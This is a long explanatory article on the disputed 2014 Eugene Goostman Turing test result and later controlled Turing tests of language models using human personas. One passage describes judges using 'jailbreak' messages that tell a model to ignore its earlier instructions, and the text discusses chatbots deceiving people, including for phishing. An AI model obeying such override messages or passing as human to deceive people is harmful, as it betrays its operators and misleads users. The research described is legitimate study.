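The University of Reading announced the result on Sunday 8 June 2014, and by Monday it was news around the world. Warwick and Shah later noted that Wikipedia's article on the Turing test, which usually had 2,000 to 3,000 views a day, had 71,578 on 9 June. So many people tried to chat with Eugene Goostman that its server crashed. By then other researchers were telling reporters that the claim was wrong.

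### From the press release to the headlines

The University of Reading's first press release credited the pass to "supercomputer Eugene Goostman" and described a battle between five supercomputers. The copy on the science news site Phys.org, *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), still has that wording. Eugene was a chatbot, and John Denning, who worked on it with Veselov, said it could run on a normal laptop. The university later replaced "supercomputer" with "computer programme" and added a note about the change. It also added the number of judges, without which readers of the first version could not know that "33% of the human judges" meant ten people.

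Many journalists had already repeated the claim. Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* lists 15 headlines that reported it as fact. Three of them called Eugene a supercomputer, including The Independent's *Turing Test breakthrough as super-computer becomes first to convince us it's human*.

Some outlets amended their stories within days, but the changes were small. On Monday morning The Verge added "allegedly" to its headline. Paul Raeburn, who reviewed the coverage for Knight Science Journalism at MIT, complained that the editors had told readers there was a controversy without explaining it. New Atlas's *Eugene Goostman chatbot claimed to have passed Turing Test* (2014) softened its wording on 10 June, but kept "supercomputer program" in the text and "has passed the Turing Test" in the photo caption. The BBC reported the criticism in its article but kept the headline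 *Computer AI passes Turing test in 'world first'* for at least two weeks.

The sceptical coverage needed correcting too. The Guardian's *Scientists dispute whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing test* (2014) at first quoted Aaron Sloman, an AI researcher and one of the judges, as calling Eugene "essentially stupid and incompetent". The newspaper removed the paragraph the next day because Sloman had been talking about a different chatbot.

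Some objections were about what Turing had written, and others were about how Warwick and Shah had run the experiment. A few critics thought no contest of this kind could show anything important. The organisers usually answered by quoting Turing, which is a good reply to an objection about his text but not to a complaint about what a short chat can reveal.

### Whether 30% is a pass mark

Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, objected in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* that Turing never set the 30% threshold the announcement relied on. He pointed instead to the question Turing asked in 1950, which was whether the judge would be wrong as often when playing the game with a machine as when playing it with a man and a woman. Shieber thought a machine should pass only if judges do no better than chance at identifying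 it, and noted that they had correctly identified Eugene almost 70% of the time.

Warwick and Shah admit that the sentence about 30% looks more like a prediction than a rule. They defend using it on the grounds that Turing gave figures for his game nowhere else, and that in 1952 he spoke of a machine passing. They therefore take the number from one text and the idea of passing from another, which describes a different design and gives no figure. The critics are right on this point, because if Turing mentioned a figure only once, and in a forecast, the natural conclusion is that he never set a numerical pass mark.

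Their standards are also open to question. The Royal Society event did not include the man–woman game, so nobody knows how often men would have fooled those judges. Comparing each judge's two verdicts gives Eugene a win rate of about 22%, which would meet Shanahan's standard only if the men had done no better. Shieber's 50% is not in Turing's paper either, but it is easier to defend, because judges cannot tell a machine that reaches it from a person.

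In *Turing Testing and the Game of Life* (2014), Harnad, who had proposed the robotic version of the test, called Turing's forecast a "throwaway remark". He accepted that the programs of the day could fulfil it, but denied that this meant anything. He was too generous about the evidence, since fooling ten judges out of 30 cannot show that a program's true rate of fooling judges is above 30%.

### Whether five minutes is enough

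Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist at Vassar College and one of the judges, told Shieber that replies were often slow. He estimated that a judge, with five minutes for both conversations, might manage only four or five exchanges with each partner, and the ten published tests support his estimate.

Loebner called the five-minute limit "scarcely very penetrating", as the BBC reported. He added that Eugene had once finished behind seven other programs in his own contest, where conversations lasted 25 minutes.

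Warwick (2014), in *How the Turing Test was passed…and why it matters*, answered that Turing had set the five minutes himself and that every Turing test since had kept to them. Not every test has, since Loebner's conversations lasted 25 minutes. Turing did specify five minutes in his forecast, but he did not say whether he meant five minutes for both players together or for each. Sloman prefers five minutes for each, and Warwick and Shah accept that he may be right.

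They also repeat Shah's practical reason for the limit, that the programs were not ready for longer tests. The reason is honest, but giving it concedes the critics' point. If a program can pass as human for five minutes but not for 20, its score depends on how long the organisers let the test run.

A year later the organisers, Warwick and Shah (2016), went further in *The Reaction to Turing2014*, agreeing that a stronger test would last longer than five minutes and require a machine to convince more than half of the judges. They attributed the second condition to Turing's 1952 broadcast, though his phrase "a considerable proportion" need not mean a majority.

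Shanahan also went beyond Turing's text when he said that Turing would have required much longer conversations as evidence of human-level AI. Turing never specified any length other than five minutes. That limit is suitable for checking his forecast, but a pass in that time is weak evidence of thinking.

### Whether the persona was fair

Ray Kurzweil, then a director of engineering at Google, disputed Warwick's statement that the conversations had been unrestricted. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) argued that a program effectively restricts the conversation when it claims to be a child who is not a native speaker of English. Shanahan accused the designers of bending the rules. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told the BBC that the result was "a great achievement", but also described the persona as a clever ruse that would constrain the conversation.

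Warwick correctly replied that nobody had told the judges that Eugene was a teenager, and that Turing never required a machine to pose as an adult. Turing also allowed the machine to use tricks, including deliberate spelling mistakes. The persona also explains less than the critics thought, because none of the ten judges who failed to identify Eugene learned both its age and its country.

So the persona broke no rule, but it made the comparison less informative. The judges compared a supposed foreign child with whichever human was on the other half of the screen. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (Shah, 2014) reports that some participants were teenagers and some were not native speakers, but the organisers did not match them to Eugene. They could have used real 13-year-olds from Odessa, typing in English, as the hidden humans in Eugene's tests. The judges could not then have relied on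 odd grammar to identify the machine, and would have had to look at whether each boy was following the conversation.

### Whether the judges should have been experts

In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that simple questions were enough to expose the program. He asked the version on the public website whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. Eugene replied, "I can't make a choice right now. I should think it out later", and added that it had forgotten to ask where he was from. Asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?", and it later gave the same answer for an ant. Some people excused such replies because Eugene was presented as a 13-year-old, but Aaronson pointed out that he had known how many legs a camel has when he was 13.

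Kurzweil got similar results with arithmetic. When he asked for two plus two, Eugene called him a robot and gave the answer, 4, as his password. He then asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if it held two and he added two more. Eugene said "Not too many" and claimed to have forgotten the exact number. It apparently had a reply ready for the sum but could not recognise the same sum in a question about marbles.

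Warwick and Shah object that some critics chat with a program they already know is a program and then declare that it is obviously one, while a judge in a real test doesn't have that knowledge. They mention an Oxford philosophy professor who took part with his students in nine tests at the 2008 contest and wrote in a journal that it had been easy to tell the machines from the humans. By Warwick and Shah's account, the group got only five of the nine right.

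That is a good warning against hindsight, but it doesn't justify the claim that Eugene passed. A judge who doesn't know which player is the program can ask both the shoebox question and compare their answers. One such question may not be enough, because people sometimes answer silly questions with jokes, as one woman did when a judge asked about her left hands. But several plain questions about size, number and everyday objects would probably have exposed Eugene, and judges had time for them even in four or five exchanges. Most of the ten judges who failed to identify it spent much of their time on small talk.

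The organisers were right that Turing did not ask for expert judges, and his 1952 jury excluded them. Warwick and Shah add that one of the judges who took Eugene for a human was an expert on robotics. In their report on the experiment, they leave testing with only expert judges to future work.

Aaronson, however, complained about the level of the conversation. He pointed to Turing's example of the examiner who asks about a winter's day and Mr Pickwick. That examiner only has to follow up on answers, which requires no knowledge of computers. Choosing ordinary people as judges was faithful to Turing, but the published conversations are far below the standard of his example.

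The judges may also have needed clearer instructions. A commenter on Techdirt's article who claimed to have been a judge said there had been some confusion about the rules. That would help explain why six judges gave the same definite verdict, human or machine, to both players.

Veselov seems to have agreed with much of this. Aaronson quotes him as saying that the contest's conditions had made it simpler, and that there had been "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise".

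### Whether it was the first success

In the press release, Warwick predicted that some people would say the test had been passed before. He answered that his event had involved more side-by-side tests than any other, had been independently verified, and had not restricted the conversations.

John Barnden of the University of Birmingham and two members of RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on the regulation of robotics, verified only the judges' scores. RoboLaw was a partner in the event, so Barnden was the only one of the three from outside it. Checking the scores can catch a counting mistake, but it cannot show whether the test was well designed.

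Other researchers could not examine the conversations until a year after the result was announced, because the organisers wanted to publish them in academic papers first. Techdirt cited the technology entrepreneur Chris Dixon, who objected that a single test, with judges chosen by the people running it, does not justify declaring a breakthrough. Shah reasonably invited researchers who disagreed to stage their own public tests, but this did not make up for the delay in publishing the evidence.

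The critics' examples of earlier passes are also flawed. Shanahan said that PARRY had fooled 48% of psychiatrists under the same criteria, but that figure is for the computer scientists who read its transcripts. Kevin Korb, an AI researcher writing in The Conversation, suggested that ELIZA was arguably the first to pass, but its users were not trying to find out whether it was a machine. Techdirt wrote that Cleverbot had convinced 59% of judges in 2011, but the figure was an average rating, and most of the voters had only watched.

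PC Therapist is a harder case for Warwick, because five of ten judges called it human in 1991. But the judges in that contest had to keep to one topic and avoid trickery. None of these earlier programs had fooled more than 30% of judges in side-by-side tests where the judges could ask whatever they liked.

Warwick and Shah's main report accurately describes the result as the first time "in our studies" that a program had broken the 30% barrier. It also calls Eugene the first machine to pass the Turing test as Turing set it out, which is true only if his forecast was a pass mark.

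### What the organisers did not claim

Warwick and Shah never claimed that Eugene was as intelligent as a person. Three days after the announcement, Warwick wrote that "We should not overstate the results", since two thirds of the judges had not been fooled. In December 2015 the organisers published their fullest defence, *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*. It is partly a joke at the expense of Shanahan and Kurzweil, whose views they combine into one argument:

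1. A machine that passes the Turing test has human-level intelligence. They attribute this to Shanahan.
2. Machines with human-level intelligence will bring about the singularity, the point at which machines design ever more powerful machines and humans lose control, and this will be the end of humanity. They attribute this to Kurzweil.
3. Eugene passed the test in June 2014.
4. Humanity should therefore be finished.

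People still existed when the paper was published, so at least one of the premises had to be false. Warwick and Shah reject the first. In their view, passing shows that a machine can communicate, but not that it has human-level intelligence or consciousness. They note that Turing allowed for machines that think very differently from people. They add that nobody would call a silent or switched-off machine intelligent, although it could pass under their rules.

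The argument has a gap, because Shanahan and Kurzweil both rejected the third premise. Shanahan thought Eugene was nowhere near human-level intelligence and therefore could not have passed. Humanity's survival is no evidence against that position. Kurzweil still believed that the test, "with the right rules", was the right way to assess human-level intelligence, and he turned down congratulations on winning his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029.

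Warwick and Shah are right that their test could not establish human-level intelligence, since nobody could do that from five or six messages. But if a pass shows only that a program can hold a short conversation, it is hard to see why this one would go down in history as one of AI's "most exciting" milestones, as Warwick said in the original announcement.

In The Independent, Warwick had also quoted Turing as saying that a machine indistinguishable from a human in text conversation could be said to think. Those words are not in the 1950 paper. Eugene would have failed that standard anyway, because most of the judges could tell it from a person.

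Warwick also argued that the result was a warning about cybercrime. A fraudster sending phishing emails needs to trick only a tiny fraction of recipients, so a program that fools a minority could do real damage. This argument doesn't depend on whether Eugene thinks, or on any pass mark. But the judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, while the target of a fraud may suspect nothing, so we can't infer from Eugene's score how many people such a program would deceive.

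### Whether such a contest matters

Harnad thinks the purpose of the Turing test is to explain the mind. In his view, researchers should try to build a system that can do everything a person can do, for a lifetime if necessary, because explaining how it works would also explain how the mind works. Asking people whether they can tell it from a human makes sense only once the system has those abilities. On this view, a score after five minutes is as uninformative as an opinion poll.

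This is a good aim for cognitive science, and much more demanding than fooling a third of a panel. It is less convincing as an account of what Turing wrote, since he never mentioned a lifetime of testing. It is also hard to apply, because researchers who want a verdict have to stop testing at some point and decide how many errors to accept.

Others thought the contest rewarded the wrong skills. Minsky told The Guardian that people learn nothing from poorly designed experiments, and suggested asking the program whether you can push a car with a string. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by Knight Science Journalism, wrote that a machine has to make something up if a judge asks how tall it is, so the winners rely on bluster. A judge at the Royal Society did ask Eugene its height, and it answered about 160 cm.

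Marcus later co-chaired a workshop called "Beyond the Turing Test", whose announcement Kurzweil reprinted. The organisers wanted to replace the test with a championship of three to five tasks. Marcus proposed that programs watch a video or listen to a podcast they had never encountered and answer questions about it. Shieber and Block agreed to serve as advisers.

Korb and Kurzweil still thought a properly run test would be worth passing. Kurzweil had predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that people would announce a pass too early and that informed observers would debunk the claims. He expected most people to agree that a machine had passed only long after one had done so.

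Later experimenters did not accept Eugene's result as a pass. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen said that no system had passed a standard three-party test before the language models in their experiment. They asked whether judges could pick out the human more often than they would by guessing, which is essentially the standard Shieber had applied to Eugene in 2014.

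## Controlled Turing tests of language models, 2023 to 2026

The first large tests of language models used the two-party format. More than 1.5 million people played the online game "Human or Not?" in 2023, chatting for two minutes with either a stranger or a language model playing a persona. Players identified their partner in 68% of all games but in only 60% of those against a model, according to Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*

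Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave judges five minutes. The judges called OpenAI's GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent. A repeat with the newer GPT-4o came closer to a pass, with judges calling the model human 77% of the time and people 71%.

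Three-party tests were much harder for models of that generation. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) cites two in which judges correctly identified older models as machines more than 90% of the time. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues ran one of these tests in New Zealand without a time limit (*The Imitation Game According To Turing*, 2025). Judges took about 14 minutes on average, and 36 of 37 correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine.

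Temtsin and colleagues also ran the man–woman game, which Copeland's scoring rule requires but the Royal Society event left out. Judges identified the man in only 16 of 37 games, so men fooled them 57% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4-Turbo. With so few games, the men's true rate could be between about 41% and 71%. Temtsin and colleagues concluded that experimenters could use 50% as the standard and skip the man–woman game.

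The researchers may have handicapped the model by telling it to pose as a student having a chat, but also to write formally, in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. Few students chat like that, and the experiment did not include a second set of instructions for comparison.

### A thousand games in San Diego

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released a preprint on their own three-party experiment in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human.

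Each judge chatted with a program and a person on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Unlike the judges at the Royal Society, they could not answer "unsure" or give both the same verdict. The software delayed each program's message according to its length, so that an instant reply wouldn't reveal the program. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which kept them from choosing a pass mark to suit the results.

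Jones and Bergen gave some of the models only the rules of the game, some recent news, and an explanation that they were taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human. They gave other models the same information but also told them to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts (sets of written instructions) on seven models.

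The table gives the win rates in the 1,023 games they analysed. LLaMa-3.1-405B is a model from Meta, the owner of Facebook.

| Program | Games | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 247 | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 123 | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 28% | 42% | 36% |
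| ELIZA | 133 | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges asked to tell GPT-4.5 with its persona from a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human nearly three times out of four. They picked it half as often when it had no persona.

ELIZA's 23% is almost the same as Eugene Goostman's score, which is 22% when its 2014 verdicts are recounted as a win rate. The tests differed in ways that could favour either program. Eugene played only 30 games, and its judges did not have to choose one player. Unlike the human players in Jones and Bergen's study, Eugene's human rivals did not have to persuade the judge that they were human. The scores therefore can't be used to rank the programs, but they give no reason to think that Eugene, which was announced as the first program to pass, was any better at imitating a person than ELIZA, which dates from 1966.

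### How to test for no difference

Because a program passes when judges do no better than chance, Hayes and Ford's objection to experiments designed to find no difference applies here too. Jones and Bergen answered it in three steps:

1. They checked that judges could identify a weak program. ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50% in both groups, so the judges were not all guessing.
2. They tested whether each model's win rate was also significantly below 50%. For the two models with a persona, it was not.
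3. They tested whether the win rate was significantly above 50%. For GPT-4.5 with the persona it was, in both groups. For LLaMa it was above 50% only among the Prolific workers.

The second step gives weak evidence when a score is close to 50%. Students chose LLaMa in 49 of 108 games, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 55%, so they may have been guessing or may have been able to pick out the person nearly two times in three.

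ELIZA's score is also consistent with a good deal of guessing. If some judges tossed a coin and the rest always recognised ELIZA as the machine, the coin-tossers would have to account for 46% of its games to produce a score of 23%. But coin-tossing pulls every score towards 50%, so it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. If 46% of GPT-4.5's games were coin tosses too, the other judges must have judged the model to be the human more than 90% of the time. The true share of guessers was probably smaller, because many of the judges who chose ELIZA gave a reason, such as that an AI wouldn't be so rude.

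GPT-4.5's result therefore holds up best, but a program that judges take for the human in 73% of games is distinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person might win most games against another. That is a reasonable defence of calling the result a pass. However, the judges never learned whether they had been right. If they had, some might have noticed that the more convincing partner was usually the machine, and a judge who reversed every choice would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 73% of games.

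### What the judges asked

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions into types, and one game could contain several types. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether their partner was human in 19%. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question Turing used as an example.

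Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Judges rarely used these methods, so those who did may just have been better judges. The more popular questions were less useful. Asking about the weather or about human experiences worked worst, perhaps because people have written so much about both that a model can easily imitate what they say.

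Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing the style of the writing (27% of cases) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were most accurate when they considered how directly a partner answered questions, or when they judged a partner to be human for not knowing something. Turing expected the machine to hide its skill at arithmetic, but a modern model has to hide far more, including how much it knows.

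The students did better than the Prolific workers with all but one type of question. They asked more about logic and mathematics, and they could also ask a fellow student about campus slang or where to have lunch. Even so, most of them chose GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow student.

### Longer conversations

The median conversation in these games had eight messages, so a judge typed about four to each partner. The judges who talked to Eugene Goostman had typed five or six. Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit stops judges from looking more closely, and recommend 14 to 23 minutes when the pass mark is 50%.

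Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new Prolific workers, who could not end a game early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 with the persona won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa with the persona won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). The judges again did no better than chance against either model, and GPT-5's score was just above chance.

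The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. If time made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as each of these about one time in ten. But the judges were still far from identifying LLaMa reliably, so the five-minute limit cannot be the main reason it passed. Temtsin and colleagues' own data support this, since judges in their experiment were not significantly more accurate in longer games. The newer models and the better persona are more likely explanations for the difference between the two experiments.

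Nobody has shown how LLaMa or GPT-5 would do in a test lasting several hours, or against trained judges. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers, or letting them practise with feedback. They found no sign that judges who used chatbots often or knew more about language models were more accurate. This is some evidence that the judges weren't unusually naive, but it doesn't show whether practice at detecting chatbots would help.

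### Who writes the persona

These passes depended on a persona that a human wrote. In the earlier two-party tests, the persona was a young person who uses slang, makes spelling mistakes and doesn't take the game very seriously. Temtsin and colleagues saw a "strong resemblance" between this persona and Eugene Goostman. The three-party tests used a similar persona, which, like Eugene's supposed age, gives the judge an innocent explanation for a short or evasive answer.

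Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no persona prompt. They add that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the model has to seem more human than a real person does. The argument about training is sound, but the one about tricks is weaker, because judges who decide mainly by writing style may prefer a stylistic trick to a real person. Jones and Bergen concede that the hidden humans might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played a slangy 19-year-old. Testing this would show how much of the model's win rate came from the role.

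A Finnish experiment in May 2026 removed most of the human help. Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) described the test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write its own prompt. It wrote instructions to play a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, hesitates, forgets details and is sometimes sarcastic, and to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval.

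Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail. Finnish makes up much less of a model's training text than English does, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had struggled to pass as members of the majority.

The judges could ask anything, and there was no time limit. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average while also answering another judge's questions. Of the 36 judges, 17 picked the person, 16 picked the model, and 3 were so uncertain that Segersven and Henttonen counted them as undecided.

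The model passed under the preregistered rule because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. But with only 36 judges, that rule was not demanding. Excluding undecided judges, the model's win rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 65%. If judges could pick the person 65% of the time, a test of this size would fail to detect it more often than not. The test also did not include a weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention. The software gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could match it.

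The judges' reasons are more informative than the final score. Judges cited colloquial language 23 times as evidence that an answer came from a person. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In one game, a judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. The person suggested exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge attributed the model's answer to the person because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. Judges who relied on what they knew about language models were right more often than wrong.

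The judges had a false belief about what models can do, and a different group might not share it. Segersven had earlier helped run a test among rock climbers, in which a model used climbing slang correctly but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Clues the judges missed

Judges may fail to identify a machine because its writing contains no distinguishing signs or because they overlook them. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave 3,824 people a short story about a situation such as a misunderstanding or a lie. Each person then read two correct answers to a question about a character's thoughts, one written by a person and one by a model. Each reader made one choice, with half asked to identify the person's answer and half the model's.

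A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 93%. The readers did better than chance against both GPT models, but on a scale where 0 means guessing, their score for finding the person's answer fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's, and many readers still used length as a clue when it no longer separated GPT-5 from people. Denser punctuation and fewer typing errors would have been better clues. GPT-5 scored about 2 on the same scale when it acted as the judge.

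In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave programs 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing test games and had them identify which conversation in each pair was with a person. The human judges had been right in 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, was right in 89%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%.

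The human judges had been able to ask their own questions, while the programs could only read the transcripts. Even so, the persona misled two of the programs in much the same way as it had misled people:

| Judge | Correct when the model had no persona | Correct when it had one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero, which relies on how predictable the wording is, did about equally well in both cases. It identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. GPTZero detects statistical patterns typical of language models, which ELIZA's replies don't have.

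The comparison by Hager and colleagues is not entirely fair to people, because the judging programs are newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on those models' writing. But together with the work of Zhao and colleagues, it strongly supports the narrower reading of the Turing test results, which is that untrained people could not distinguish GPT-4.5 from a person in a short chat, even though its text still differed measurably from a person's.

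### Speech

Judges were better at identifying machines that spoke aloud. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds between 28 people and nine speech-to-speech systems from 2025. They mixed these with recorded conversations between two people and scripted dialogues read by text-to-speech software. Visitors to a website listened and decided whether the second speaker was human. By September 2025, 397 visitors had given 2,968 verdicts.

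Listeners called the nine systems human between 7% and 31% of the time. They called real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The design even favoured the machines, because Li and colleagues discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not imitate.

The systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people did. Listeners could detect them by their regular rhythm, misplaced stress and lack of "um", hedges and audible breathing. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, against 64% for those who knew it least, so experience seems to help more with voices than it did with Jones and Bergen's typed chats. The test used 2025 systems and very short recordings, and listeners could not ask questions. The results may not last, since more natural speech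 would remove most of the clues.

### Imitating a particular person

Imitating someone to their friends and relatives is a harder test than imitating them to strangers, who know far less about them. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It drew on a personality test, a short autobiography and about 434,000 messages from ten years of his chats. His friends then chatted with two players about a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and had to say which one was him.

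When the system competed with another friend who was pretending to be the author, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 games. When it competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and these games all concern one man, so they can't show that the system beats his friends or that it loses to him. When groups of friends played without any AI, judges picked the right person in only 17 of 30 games.

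The judges recognised the author's vocabulary and emojis but thought the system overdid them. One noticed that it never objected to being called incompetent, although the real man would have. Before learning the truth, 6 of the 20 friends said they suspected an AI was involved.

Two related studies also found that close acquaintances are hard to fool. In *IMPersona* (2025), people who knew the person being imitated called the best system human in 44% of conversations. That system had been further trained on the person's own messages and could look up memories. The best prompt-only system reached 25%. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers chose some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real ones, but seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. These numbers are rough because there were so few judges, but the result is to be expected, since a stranger doesn't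 know how the imitated person writes and can judge only whether a reply sounds human.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on a much more demanding test for their 2002 bet. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass by the end of 2029. Kapor, who doubted that a machine could convincingly discuss human life without having lived it, bet against him. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

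Under their rules, three human judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by typed messages. Every interview lasts two hours, so each judge spends eight hours on the test. The judges then say which candidates they think are human and rank all four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges must call it human.
2. Its median rank must be at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the three people.

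In Jones and Bergen's longest games, the judge had 15 minutes for two partners, or about seven and a half minutes each. The bet allows 16 times as long. The Finnish games came closer in length, but most of their judges asked only a few questions. None of these experiments followed the bet's rules, so it remains open until the end of 2029.

The rules deal well with the complaint about short chats, but the jury is very small. A program that convinces each judge half of the time would have an even chance of convincing at least two of the three. One that convinces each judge only 30% of the time would still meet the first condition in about 22% of attempts. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but repeating the whole test with new judges would be a better safeguard.

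### A test of humanlikeness

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the Turing test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." He points out that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and he does not take his own result as proof that GPT-4.5 is as intelligent as a person.

The win rates support him, because two of the results would not make sense if the test measured intelligence. GPT-4.5 scored 36% without the persona and 73% with it, though its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same. GPT-4o without a persona scored no better than ELIZA, though it can write a program or explain a theorem and ELIZA cannot.

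Jones and Bergen add that the test measures humanlikeness only by the judge's idea of it. A program can therefore beat real people by matching what judges expect of a person and avoiding what they expect of a machine. The Finnish judges expected machines to write formally, so a model that wrote colloquially seemed more human to them than the person did. The same model may do worse once people learn that models can write colloquially.

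The Turing test has rewarded humanlikeness from the beginning, since Turing conceded that a machine might think and still fail. This mattered less in 1950, because no machine could keep up a conversation, and intelligence seemed to be the main thing machines lacked.

Some of that link remains, because a persona prompt would do nothing for ELIZA, which cannot follow instructions, and a model needs considerable skill with language to stay in character for 15 minutes while a stranger tries to expose it as a machine. Bergen thinks the models had this skill but were less able to work out on their own "what it would take to appear human-like". ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have worked this out in the Finnish test, since it wrote its own persona after being given a short description of the task.

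## Criteria for human-level intelligence, 2005 to 2026

Researchers were looking for a replacement for the Turing test long before a language model passed it. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, noticed a paradox in critics' complaints about the test. They said it had put AI on the wrong track because it was too concerned with language and behaviour, but then they demanded even broader and harder tests.

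Later proposals required a machine to do what people can do, without having to pass for a person. Some researchers designed puzzles that tricks should not solve, while others proposed counting jobs, abilities or hours of work. Many were trying to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the range of mental work. Every such criterion needs a human baseline, a figure for how well people do, and the result depends heavily on which people are tested.

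### Pronouns and common sense

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of questions about sentences, with no conversation or judge. One sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the question is "What is too big?" Readers answer at once that the trophy is. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after the AI researcher Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair in 1972.

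The two versions have the same grammar, so grammar can't settle what "it" refers to. Counting which words occur together doesn't help much either, since trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. A reader seems to need a fact about the world, namely that a large object won't fit in a small container. Eugene Goostman could answer a hard question with a joke, but a program given a Winograd schema has to pick one of two answers. Guessing gets 50% right, and people get more than 90% right.

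At a contest in 2016, the best program scored 58% in one round. Guessing would have scored about 45% in that round, because some questions had more than two possible answers. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar sentences scored above 90%.

One early method lets a model answer without stating any fact about containers. The programmer writes out both readings, one ending "because the trophy is too big" and the other "because the suitcase is too big". The model calculates which sentence is more probable, given the text it has learnt from, and the program chooses that reading.

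A model that gets these probabilities right may have learnt the fact about containers in its own way. But Levesque had hoped that a program with enough common sense for the schemas would have enough for much else, and the models of 2019 still made absurd mistakes outside this format. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 review, "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge".

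### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought the trouble lay in measuring skill at all. His 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers can buy skill at almost any fixed task, either by writing their own knowledge into the program or by giving it enough practice. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else.
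2. A high score therefore reveals little about a system's intelligence unless we know how much knowledge and practice went into it.
3. A system is intelligent to the extent that it can turn a little knowledge and practice into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

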